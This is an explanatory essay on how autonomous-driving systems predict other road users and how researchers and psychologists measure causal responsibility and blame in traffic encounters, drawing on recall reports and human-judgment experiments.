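# Human-like responsibility metrics for aligning autonomous driving predictions with human values

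## What is a responsibility metric, and what does a driving system predict?

A responsibility metric is a formula or learned model that scores how much each road user contributed to an encounter's safety or failure. Roboticists and traffic researchers build these metrics because automated cars share the road with human drivers, and much of driving consists of small negotiations over who goes first. An automated car has to predict how people will handle those negotiations and handle its own side in a way they will accept, and a responsibility metric might help with both.

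In an ordinary highway merge, car A comes down an on-ramp and car B is already in the lane A has to join. A moves into the gap ahead of B, and B can either brake to make room or keep its speed and let the gap close. Either car could be the automated one.

The cars' distances and speeds often determine which one goes first. If A is 50 metres from the merge point at 20 metres per second, it arrives in 2.5 seconds. If B is 150 metres away at 30 metres per second, it arrives in 5 seconds, so A goes first and neither driver has to give way. If B is only 75 metres away at the same speed, both cars arrive together unless one gives way. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the order in such close cases depends on social convention, competition or cooperation between the drivers.

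### How an automated car predicts and plans

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Prediction, also called trajectory prediction, forecasts where those objects will be over the next few seconds. It uses each object's recent track and, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the layout of the surrounding scene. The planner then chooses the car's path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

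Suppose A is the automated car. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect B, and the software records B's movement over the last few seconds. The prediction module might then assign a 70% probability to B slowing down and a 30% probability to B holding its speed. The planner uses these forecasts as constraints as it searches for a path that avoids where B is likely to be.

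A bad forecast at this stage directly affects the path the car plans. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the collision to a forecasting error. At speeds above 40 mph, when another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the Zoox software could be wrongly confident that the car would keep coming. It could then plan around that forecast and leave too little time to avoid a collision.

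Newer systems separate the modules less sharply. Engineers had found that a prediction module trained on its own might produce forecasts that the planner could not use well, so many now train all the modules together to optimise the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects for later steps, and another that reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show a single decoder that outputs both the car's own driving actions and its predictions about others. Competitive end-to-end systems still typically keep prediction as an explicit intermediate task, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

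The same work points to a simplification in the textbook chain that matters a great deal for merging. Information runs only from prediction to planning, yet what B does depends partly on what A does. B may brake if A edges over early, but has no reason to if A hangs back. Researchers are therefore paying more attention to methods that compute the forecast and the plan together.

Predictors learn from recordings of human driving. A model might receive three seconds of traffic and predict the next five. Training compares the prediction with what the driver did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, with large errors weighted more heavily.

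A model can predict the order in which cars merge without representing how one driver makes room for another. Srinivasan and colleagues trained three predictors on the same recordings from two US highways, then studied the forecasts much as a behavioural scientist would study people. All three almost perfectly reproduced the human pattern of who passes the merge point first (R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match), even though one of them forecasts each car without using any information about the traffic around it.

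The models had more trouble reproducing courtesy, which highway drivers sometimes show by changing lanes to let a merging car in. On one of the two highways, people changed lanes at a different rate when a merging car was due at the merge point within a second of them. None of the three models reproduced this difference, and the model with the lowest RMSE predicted the fewest lane changes. The evidence for the human pattern is thin because the difference was statistically significant on only one highway, at one of five time windows (p = 0.037), and Srinivasan and colleagues counted every lane change in the window as possibly courteous. But the mismatch between RMSE and the predicted lane changes doesn't depend on that test.

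A better predictor would narrow this gap, but its predictions still wouldn't establish how drivers ought to behave. A model might correctly learn that seven in ten drivers in B's position brake. But the recorded paths don't show whether the seven are considerate, whether the other three are rude, or whether B should have braked at all. A car that learns to drive by copying will copy both habits. Vanhoucke's talk on Waymo's work, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a related problem, in which models that remember and copy what the expert did can end up misaligned because their training objective is incomplete or badly specified.

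### Cause, blame, fault and duty

If B keeps its speed and the two cars collide, people will want to know who was responsible, but "responsible" can mean several things.

Causal responsibility is how far an agent's action brought about the outcome. The standard test is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The collision would have been avoided if A had stayed on the ramp or if B had braked, so both drivers count as causes. This is why causation alone rarely settles an argument about a crash.

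Blame adds a judgment that someone was at fault, and it usually takes account of what each driver knew, intended and could expect of the other. We would judge B's driver differently for seeing A's indicator and speeding up to close the gap than for never seeing A, even if the cars ended up in the same places. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) singles out knowledge as crucial for telling blameworthiness apart from responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) argues that causal responsibility can still be a precondition for blame, praise and legal liability. That is part of its appeal to engineers, who can compute it from positions and speeds without knowing what either driver knew or intended.

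Legal fault depends on rules, so the law and the onlookers may well disagree if B had the right of way but closed the gap out of spite. Regulators already apply rules of this kind to automated cars. In May 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the company Avride after its cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, or directly into them. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) raises the possibility of "inappropriate assertiveness" and of traffic violations. Avride's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), covers 223 vehicles whose software could, in car A's position, start a merge without properly yielding to a car in the next lane.

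All of this concerns events that have already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to keep what happens next safe. For example, while A is still drifting across the line, B's driver can see the danger and has some duty to brake, no matter who caused it.

A minor crash in Silicon Valley on 14 February 2016 illustrates the differences between these meanings of responsibility. A Google self-driving car pulled out at under 2 mph to get around some sandbags and collided with a city bus travelling at 15 mph. The Business Journal (2016) reported that both the software and the test driver had predicted the bus would yield. Google accepted some responsibility on the ground that "if our car hadn't moved, there wouldn't have been a collision". This argument is purely causal and applies equally to the bus. The transit authority said it would investigate to determine liability, according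 to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google at fault for its self-driving car crash?*, so the legal question was still open after Google's admission. Google also changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often, as Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* noted. This forward-looking change makes a repeat less likely but doesn't settle who was at fault for the crash.

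A car can also help cause a crash without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway it was not qualified for and stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it safely. A fifth swung out and struck a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing. The Waymo helped cause the crash by stopping there, but it is much less obvious how much blame it deserves compared with the fifth driver, since four others had passed safely.

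### Three quantities under one name

Researchers use "responsibility" for at least three different quantities, and the papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The first is a model that takes a description of an event and predicts how much blame people would assign. It succeeds if its predictions match their answers. In the story where B sped up to close the gap, the model should assign B more blame than it would assign a driver who never saw A, because people tend to judge that way.

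A second family of metrics calculates who caused a conflict or failed to prevent it, without surveying people's opinions. George and colleagues measure how far one agent's move shrinks the set of collision-free actions open to another, compared with the move people would normally expect of the first agent. If A is expected to stay on the ramp, which would leave B 100 equally sized safe options, but A merges and leaves B only 40, A's score is 0.6. In *CARGO* (2026), a method for training cooperating vehicles, causal responsibility is the avoidable risk in an agent's action, relative to the risk expected under a safe reference policy. Both calculations need a standard of proper conduct, and the result depends heavily on which standard is chosen. Under George and colleagues' definition, an agent that does the expected thing scores zero towards the others, so if A is expected to join the traffic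 at the end of the ramp, the same merge scores zero.

The remaining kind measures how much each driver gives way. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired control, meaning the acceleration and steering it would choose if alone. If B wanted to hold 30 metres per second but braked, while A accelerated just as it would have on an empty road, B carried all the responsibility because only B adjusted. The paper estimates each agent's share from recorded behaviour using a control barrier function, which turns a safety condition into limits on each vehicle's control. A related earlier paper, *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (2023), measures how far an agent takes the welfare of others into account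 and builds the result into a predictor.

The three kinds of metric assign responsibility differently in an uneventful merge where A pushes in and B brakes. Under the second kind, A is responsible, because A took away B's options. Under the third, B is responsible, because B made room. A model of people's verdicts may assign little responsibility, since nothing went wrong. The metrics measure different things, so they shouldn't be expected to agree.

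A high score also means different things in different metrics. In George and colleagues' metric, a positive score marks an agent as assertive. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, by Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), which studies robots moving among pedestrians, a high score means that the agent did most to defuse the conflict. In one of their simulations, a robot bears down from behind on a slower walker, Alice, who has to jump aside. Alice gets 100% of the responsibility and the robot gets none, although Probst and colleagues call the robot's conduct completely unacceptable. They warn that their metric has no direct normative meaning without the context. They also describe what they measure as causal responsibility, although the metric measures who gave way, so the three kinds of responsibility are not cleanly separated.

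The third kind is also hard to test, because recordings show what drivers did but nobody has labelled them with the true shares of responsibility. Remy, Chang and Leung therefore test their model indirectly in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026), by checking whether the driving it implies matches the recorded driving. Five versions of the model were off by 18 to 22 centimetres on average over one second of traffic at a single intersection. A similar network that predicted the vehicles' controls directly, without modelling responsibility, was off by only 14 centimetres, but its predictions don't show who accommodated whom.

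### What "aligned with human values" means here

Remy and colleagues hope to help engineers design agents "whose behaviors are aligned with human values". In this literature, the phrase mostly refers to conduct that other people on the road accept as considerate and reasonable. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, give the fullest definition of the related idea of socially compliant driving. A car drives this way if it behaves predictably and meets the social expectations of those around it in situations such as roundabouts, unprotected left turns and highway merging. The definition also includes local driving culture and both formal and informal rules.

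A car can miss this target by being too pushy or too cautious. Avride's cars apparently pushed in where they should have waited. In Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes, Waymo's mistakes were almost always due to excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. Both kinds of mistake unsettle the people nearby, who expect a driver to yield sometimes and go at other times. Pushy drivers would happily accept a car that always gave way to them, so it remains unclear whether acceptance is the right target.

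## By what reasoning do people decide who is responsible?

Whether people accept a car's driving depends partly on whom they hold responsible when an encounter goes badly. Psychologists have built models that predict these judgments, and one of the most developed builds on people's habit of thinking in counterfactuals. After a collision at the merge, an onlooker may hold B responsible because they imagine that the cars would have missed each other if B had braked.

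### The counterfactual simulation model

*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) turns this habit into a quantitative model. It uses colliding balls, which have no motives to complicate the judgment. Ball A hits ball B, B rolls through a gate, and people judge whether A caused that.

*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) explains how the model judges whether ball A caused ball B to go through the gate. The model removes A from the actual scene, leaves everything else unchanged, and simulates where B would have rolled. Because that path is uncertain, the model repeats the simulation many times, randomly varying B's velocity from the moment the simulated scene departs from the real one. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that A caused B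 to go through. The theory is that people run similar simulations in their heads, using an intuitive grasp of physics.

That 75% is the degree of confidence that A made a difference, not A's share of the responsibility, so the figures for several causes needn't add up to 100%. Suppose an onlooker replays the merge 100 times with B braking, and the cars miss each other in 90 of those runs. In another 100 runs, A waits on the ramp, and the cars miss each other in 99. The onlooker would then be nearly certain that each driver was a cause of the collision.

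The evidence for the balls is strong. One group of participants watched 18 clips and rated whether A caused B to go through the gate. Another group rated whether B would have missed the gate without A. The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96). Differences between the collisions might have explained this, so the experimenters also made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In one pair, A knocks B away from the gate in both clips, but in one of them something else would have blocked B anyway. Participants judged that A prevented B from going through in the clip where B's path was otherwise clear, but not in the one where it would have been blocked.

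Eye movement data support the same conclusion. When participants had to answer a causal question, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they only had to report where B went.

People seem to consider more than whether removing a cause would change the outcome. In a pile-up, one car might hit a stationary car and shove it into a third. Without the middle car, the first would have hit the third anyway, so by the removal test the middle car made no difference. The model therefore also tests whether shifting the candidate cause slightly would change how the outcome comes about. Shifting the middle car would change how the third car is hit, so the middle car counts as a cause, though a weaker one. Participants who watched the same arrangement with balls gave the middle ball a fairly high rating.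 But hardly anyone would blame a driver for being shoved, so a model built for balls needs to be extended before it can be applied to drivers.

### What people expect of a driver

Removing a ball is an obvious change to imagine, but removing a car doesn't help people assign responsibility for a two-car collision, because removing either car always prevents the crash. The onlooker has to imagine a driver behaving differently, which could happen in many ways. Gerstenberg points out that the law uses two such tests. Under the but-for test, a court considers what would have happened without the defendant's action, and under the reasonable person test, it considers how a reasonable person would have acted in the defendant's place.

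Expectations help determine which alternative people imagine. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, draw on research in which people often imagined alternatives to abnormal events more easily than to normal ones. If drivers on a road normally brake for merging traffic, B's failure to brake stands out, and people will picture B braking. If merging cars normally wait, people will picture A waiting. People who learned to drive in different places can therefore judge the same crash differently. George and colleagues' causal metric depends on expectations in much the same way.

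Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) found in *Lucky or clever?* that an unexpected action can also raise or lower the credit someone gets, depending on whether it suggests they will perform well or badly in future. On that account, a driver who avoids a crash with an unusual but skilful swerve should gain credit, but one who closes their eyes and gets lucky should not.

### What the driver knew

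If B's driver never saw A, the driver had no reason to brake, so it seems unfair to picture B braking. But people can start earlier and picture the driver looking. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, propose that this is how people judge someone who did harm unknowingly. In their opening example, Rose is late for the dentist and parks in a space reserved for disabled people. She didn't know it was reserved, but she didn't check.

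In their first study, participants read stories of this kind and gave low responsibility ratings to people who had no chance to find out about the harm. People who could have found out but chose not to received higher ratings, which did not differ significantly from those of people who knew. In a second study, participants were more lenient towards someone who wanted to check but couldn't, and more lenient still towards someone who checked and got wrong information. They were also more lenient if finding out would have taken a lot of effort. By the same reasoning, a driver who fails to see A should get little sympathy if they didn't check the mirror, but more if a lorry blocked their view.

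### A shared commute that ends late

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) combines expectation and the counterfactual outcome in one formula and tests it on a car whose driving is shared by an AI and a human named Jane. They have to cross an eight-by-eight grid of streets and reach Jane's workplace before time runs out. Jane knows which roads are closed and where traffic tends to build up, but not where it has built up today. The AI knows about today's traffic but not about the closures. Neither knows about an accident until the car gets close to it.

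One of them starts driving. At a random moment the AI asks Jane whether they should switch, and whoever she picks drives until the car arrives or time runs out. The formula for Jane's responsibility depends on that decision:

r_H = α₁ + α₂E + α₃C + α₄(E × C)

Here r_H is how responsible people hold Jane for the late arrival, and the α's are weights that the researchers fitted to participants' ratings, with α₁ as a baseline. E is the probability that Jane would have decided the other way, given what she believed at the time. C is the probability that the other decision would have got them there on time. The last term lets E and C interact, so that people can hold Jane especially responsible if the other choice would have worked and she had good reason to expect that.

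Both probabilities come from simulation. A simulated driver tends to take the route that looks quickest from what it knows, and the simulated Jane tends to pick whoever looks more likely to succeed. Suppose Jane keeps driving although she gives herself a 50% chance of arriving on time and the AI 75%. At the sensitivity Tsirtsis and colleagues chose, the simulated Jane hands over about 88% of the time, so E is about 0.88. If the two chances had looked equal to her, E would be 0.5. C comes from 300 simulated trips in which the AI drives the rest of the way on the real grid, including any jams Jane didn't know about. If 240 arrive on time, C is 0.8.

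Fifty people watched 16 trips, all of them failures, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible Jane and the AI each were. The trips formed eight pairs. Within each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but the traffic elsewhere on the grid differed, so Jane's other option would have succeeded in only one of the two trips. The researchers mirrored the grids to stop participants from recognising the pairs.

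If people judge by what would have happened, they should hold Jane more responsible in the twin scenario where the other decision would have worked. On average they did, by 6.48 points, but the 95% interval (−0.75 to 13.78) includes zero, so the experiment can't establish whether the counterfactual outcome mattered. Some participants held Jane slightly less responsible when the other decision would have worked.

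The formula as a whole did better, with predictions that correlated with participants' average rating of Jane on each trip at r = 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simple model that used only the time she spent in control. Most of that success seems to come from E. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested reduced versions of the formula on ratings left out of the fitting, E alone did nearly as well as the full formula, and C alone did no better than time in control. Participants apparently cared much more about whether Jane's choice looked foolish when she made it than about whether the alternative would have worked.

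For the AI, by contrast, time in control alone predicted the average ratings at r = 0.96. The formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues designed for the AI, which draws on whether the car would have arrived on time without the AI's help, reached only r = 0.64. But ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip, so there was little variation for either model to explain.

The picture changes again when the models have to predict each participant's ratings of Jane separately:

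| What the model uses | Participants it fits best, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Time in control | 21 |
| E only | 11 |
| E and C, added | 7 |
| E × C only | 5 |
| C only | 3 |
| Full formula | 3 |

The full formula gives the best overall predictions but is the best model for only three people. This can easily happen when people judge by different rules. Suppose Ann's ratings depend only on whether Jane should have known better, and Ben's only on whether the other choice would have worked. On one trip, Jane chose foolishly but the other choice would have failed too, so Ann gives her 80 and Ben gives her 20. On another trip, Jane chose sensibly but the other choice would have worked, so Ann gives her 20 and Ben gives her 80. The average is 50 both times. A formula that weighs both considerations equally predicts that average exactly but is 30 points off for both Ann and Ben on both trips.

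Another reason is that each person rated Jane only 16 times, and a formula with more weights can fit the quirks of so few ratings and then predict the next one badly. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that participants had different ideas of responsibility, and that some were less willing to think each trip through. Time in control is easier to judge by, but for 29 of the 50 participants the best-fitting version includes E or C, so most weren't judging by time alone. An engineer who tunes a car to the average rating may be matching a judgment that few people would make.

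The worst that could happen to Jane was being late for work. Nobody got hurt or broke a traffic rule, and she and the AI wanted the same thing. None of this is guaranteed when two strangers meet at a merge.

### What intention adds

Wu and colleagues studied a setting in which one party may want the other to fail. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue figure, the only one that can move boxes, either clears red's path or obstructs it. Their model infers blue's intention by working back from its moves to the goal that would make those moves sensible, a method called inverse planning. It also removes blue from the scene, as the earlier model removed a ball, and simulates whether red's result would have changed. Responsibility is a weighted sum of the two:

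Responsibility = α + β₁ × Intention + β₂ × Counterfactual

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 short animations. One group of 50 rated blue's intention, and three other groups of 50 rated red's chances without blue (the counterfactual), blue's effort, and blue's responsibility. Wu and colleagues used the other groups' ratings to predict the responsibility ratings. Intention and the counterfactual together reached r = 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the counterfactual alone. The combination was also the best model for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility, a much better result than the full formula had for Jane. Replacing intention with effort made the predictions worse, which makes sense because blue can work just as hard to obstruct red as to help.

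Individual animations show why the counterfactual still matters. When blue clears a path for red, blue gets more credit if red had no other way through than if red could have managed alone. But blue also gets some blame for obstructing red even when red would have failed anyway. Similarly, in the merge, people would probably still blame a driver who sped up to shut A out, even if a stopped truck would have blocked A anyway.

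The second experiment, with 150 people and 24 animations, used cleverer figures that could reason about each other's intentions. Sometimes blue picks up a box as if to clear the way but then leaves it there, and red loses time turning back. Similarly, a driver might flash the headlights to let A in and then accelerate. The combined model again predicted the average ratings best, at r = 0.92, but this time the counterfactual carried more weight than intention. However, the combined model was best for only 14 of the 50 individuals. For the rest, a model using either the counterfactual or intention alone did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that both intentions and alternative outcomes were harder to judge in these scenes, so people may have relied on whichever they found more informative.

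In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) found that participants assigned more responsibility to people who could influence others in a group, and more to those who knew about their influence than to those who didn't.

The third experiment examined how people judge red, the figure that blue could help or obstruct. All 100 participants judged a round in which red failed, but half first saw an earlier round with the same two figures. In some pairs of rounds, blue obstructed red the same way twice. In others, red succeeded with blue's help in the first round and ignored that help in the second. Seeing the earlier round raised red's average responsibility from 44.0 to 72.7 and lowered blue's from 59.5 to 49.9. To predict how responsible participants would hold red, Wu and colleagues changed red's beliefs instead of removing a figure, and simulated whether red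 would have succeeded if it had learned from the first round. People might likewise hold A's driver more responsible for trying the same gap again after B has closed it once.

Intention can affect what people call a cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts because a user told it to make money that way. Participants' ratings of how likely the theft would have been without the user, and without the AI, did not differ significantly. Yet they rated the user as more of a cause (82 versus 62 out of 100) and much more to blame (87 versus 47). Carro and Lagnado attribute this to people singling out whoever acted knowingly and without outside constraint. A simulation that only removes each party in turn would miss this difference.

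### From grids and stories to traffic

In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested several of these factors using a written account of a crash. They asked 2,647 people about a taxi or a self-driving car that hit another car at a busy intersection and injured that car's driver. Participants then learned whether the taxi driver or self-driving car had wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, been able to foresee it, been capable of preventing it, and tried to prevent it. The experimenters varied each of these details separately.

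The design builds on the path model of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In that model, people who think a harm was intentional look at the reasons behind it. If they think it was unintentional, they consider whether the agent should and could have prevented it.

Intention raised blame by 8.9 points out of 100, and wanting the crash raised it by 5.5. Blame fell if the crash was unforeseeable or if the driver had tried to prevent it, and trying lowered blame by about as much as intention raised it. Less capable drivers got 4.6 points more blame, although people normally excuse those who couldn't have helped it. Stojilović and colleagues attribute this to their wording, which described how good the agent was at driving, so participants may have blamed poor drivers for their lack of skill.

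The most excusable human driver in the experiment did not want or intend the crash, could not foresee it, and tried to prevent it. Participants gave this driver an average of 43 points for blame, compared with 92 for the most blamed driver. So people still assigned a good deal of blame despite all these excuses, at least in a story where someone got hurt.

Intention also mattered for the self-driving car, adding about 6 points compared with 12 for the human driver. This is consistent with *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), which used 14 driving scenarios and found that people readily explain what such cars do in terms of purposes.

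A list of factors like this seems better at ranking people by blame than at measuring how much blame each gets. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reduced the path model to yes-or-no questions and applied it to cases of harm involving generative AI. People who did not cause the harm ranked lowest, and people who caused it intentionally ranked highest. Those who caused it unintentionally ranked in between, depending on whether they had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so. When two parties were on different paths, the ranking reliably predicted which one mock jurors would find more at fault. The study found only weak support for the idea that two parties on the same path would receive similar amounts of fault.

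Some newer models work on traffic scenes directly, but researchers usually compare their results with the law or an expert's judgment. *Ethics by Design in Autonomous Driving* uses a model of driver behaviour to find the reasonable alternatives open to a driver at each decision point, much as in the reasonable person test. Its verdicts on eight simulated highway accidents closely matched those of five senior traffic police officers. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, match dashcam footage to categories of responsibility under Chinese traffic regulations. Police officers know the rules and have seen many crashes, so agreement with them doesn't show that a model can predict how other drivers would judge responsibility.

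In *From Observation to Attribution*, Zhang, Young and Anzellotti (2025) study ordinary people's judgments of real traffic videos. They extract features of each event and examine how much each feature contributes to the responsibility people assign. Video preserves details that a written story tends to lose, such as how suddenly a pedestrian steps into the road. A split-second difference in timing can determine whether an onlooker thinks the driver could have stopped.

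The full counterfactual method would reconstruct the accident itself. In *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues discuss systems that could turn security-camera footage of a crash into a detailed 3D scene, then replay it to test whether the driver's speeding caused the crash. The system would have to predict how people would have behaved in a situation that never occurred. In a later paper, *When AI meets counterfactuals* (2025), they warn that stereotypes could affect these predictions.

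## What sways blame apart from what the driver did?

Suppose B's driver brakes half a second late at the merge. People tend to blame that driver more if the cars collide and A's driver breaks a collarbone than if the cars narrowly miss each other, even though B's driver did and knew the same things in both cases. Other details can also shift blame, such as a driver's private reason for hurrying or the wording of a news report. Whether a person or a computer was driving matters too, although experiments disagree about which one gets more blame.

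### How badly it ended

The social psychologist Elaine Walster proposed in 1966 that people hold someone more responsible for an accident when its consequences are worse. Moroi tested this in *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory* by asking 153 undergraduates to assign responsibility to the perpetrators and victims of four traffic accidents. The students held the perpetrators, but not the victims, more responsible when the consequences were worse. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* describes a similar result by Tostain and Lebreuilly, whose participants held a driver more responsible for an unintentional accident when its consequences were severe.

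Psychologists at Cardiff University have measured how the severity of an outcome affects blame, in experiments that also compared human drivers with automated ones. For *The Blame Game* (2021), by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 206 people in the UK read about six emergencies, each with three endings. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. It either misses everything, hits a parked car without hurting anyone, or hits the parked car and slightly injures its own passenger. Severity had a large effect on blame (η² = 0.396), while whether a human or a machine was driving had a much smaller one (η² = 0.015). η² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in ratings goes with one factor, leaving aside the effects of the others.

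Each participant saw all three endings, which probably made the differences between them more noticeable. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by showing each participant only one kind of ending. In a typical story, a vehicle crosses the centre line to get round an obstacle and meets a car reversing out of a driveway. In the first experiment, with 129 people, the line was dashed, so crossing it was legal. Blame averaged 3.92 out of 10 for a collision and 2.15 for a near miss (η² = 0.21). In the second, with 152 people, double solid lines made crossing illegal, and the averages were 5.49 and 2.90 (η² = 0.34).

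Besides differing in harm, the endings told participants what would have happened if the vehicle had not crossed the line. After a collision, participants learned that not crossing would have turned out better, and after a near miss, that it would have turned out worse. They may have reacted partly to learning that the driver had picked the wrong option.

Part of the effect may also be reasonable, because readers can't see how skilfully the driver steered, and a crash is some evidence of poor steering. The ending did matter more in sudden emergencies, where crossing the line was easy to justify and readers mainly had the execution left to judge, than in unhurried manoeuvres such as overtaking a cyclist. But readers who reason this way will also put more blame on a skilful driver who was unlucky.

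The severity of the harm can affect blame much less outside traffic. *Investigators are human too* covers harm to hospital patients. The average rating of staff responsibility rose only from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Who gave the rating mattered more, with members of the public averaging 3.67 and clinical experts 2.82.

### The reason for hurrying

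Drivers who want a crash get more blame than those who don't, as the experiment with the taxi and the self-driving car showed. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) studied a motive that had no bearing on the crash. In the study, 174 psychology students read about John, who hits another car at an intersection while driving at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. Half read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine.

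Alicke also varied what else contributed to the crash, then asked the students to name its primary cause:

| What else contributed | Named John, who was hiding a present | Named John, who was hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| A branch covering John's stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| The other driver running a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

Overall, 49% of the students named John when he was hiding a present and 79% when he was hiding cocaine. The bottom row is the most striking because the change of motive moved the majority from the other driver to John.

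The same students also rated John's responsibility from 0 to 10, and the difference was much smaller: 6.10 when his motive was the present and 6.98 when it was the cocaine. The two results are compatible because when someone finds two causes about equally important, a slight influence is enough to change which one they name. Asking "who caused this?" may therefore show a much larger effect of motive than asking for ratings.

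Alicke proposes that people see whichever act they most want to condemn as the cause. In his second study, 290 students read about a man who misses a concert after four delays of equal length. When asked how things could have gone differently, they tended to pick the delay that was most his fault. These results suggest that blame can shape people's judgment of what caused a harm, whereas many theories assume that people first work out who caused it and then decide whom to blame.

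### The wording of the report

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave each of 999 people one of three versions of a news report about the same crash. One focused on the pedestrian, another on the driver, and the third on the driver while presenting the crash as part of a wider pattern. A pedestrian-focused report might say that a pedestrian died in a collision with a car, while a driver-focused one might say that a driver hit and killed a pedestrian. In *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, Hannigan (2021) points out that people say a car hit a person, but nobody says a hammer hit a person.

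Readers of the driver-focused version blamed the driver more, according to an extract in Streetsblog USA's *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019). BikePGH's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), reports that these readers blamed the victim 30% less. This is presumably a relative change, such as from 40 points to 28. Adding the wider pattern slightly reduced blame on the driver, increased blame on other factors, and raised support for lower speeds and better pedestrian infrastructure.

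Most participants in research on blame read about a crash instead of watching it, so the experimenter's choice of subject for each sentence may affect whom they blame. For example, "A pulled in front of B" and "B left no room for A" can describe the same merge.

### When a human and a machine share the car

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck that was turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the software had braked. An investigation later found no evidence for rumours that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people generally blame the human more in such cases.

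In the first study, 786 people in the US each read two stories about a car with a main driver and a monitor who could override the main driver. Either role could belong to a human or a machine, and both stories ended in a pedestrian's death. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course, but the monitor takes over and steers into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the monitor, and it made little difference whether the monitor was human (87 out of 100) or a machine (84). These scores combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility.

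In the other story, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the monitor does nothing, so both make a mistake. The ratings then looked quite different:

| Main driver | Monitor | Blame on main driver | Blame on monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine got 11 to 15 points less blame for the same mistake when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they apparently weren't excusing the machine as the weaker driver. Awad and colleagues leave the explanation open, but suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine.

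The size of this effect is uncertain. The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), covers five studies in which both drivers make a mistake. The human got more blame in all five, by about 17 points in the first two, 11 in the fourth, and only 3 or 4 in the others. One of the small differences came from the largest sample, 2,000 people.

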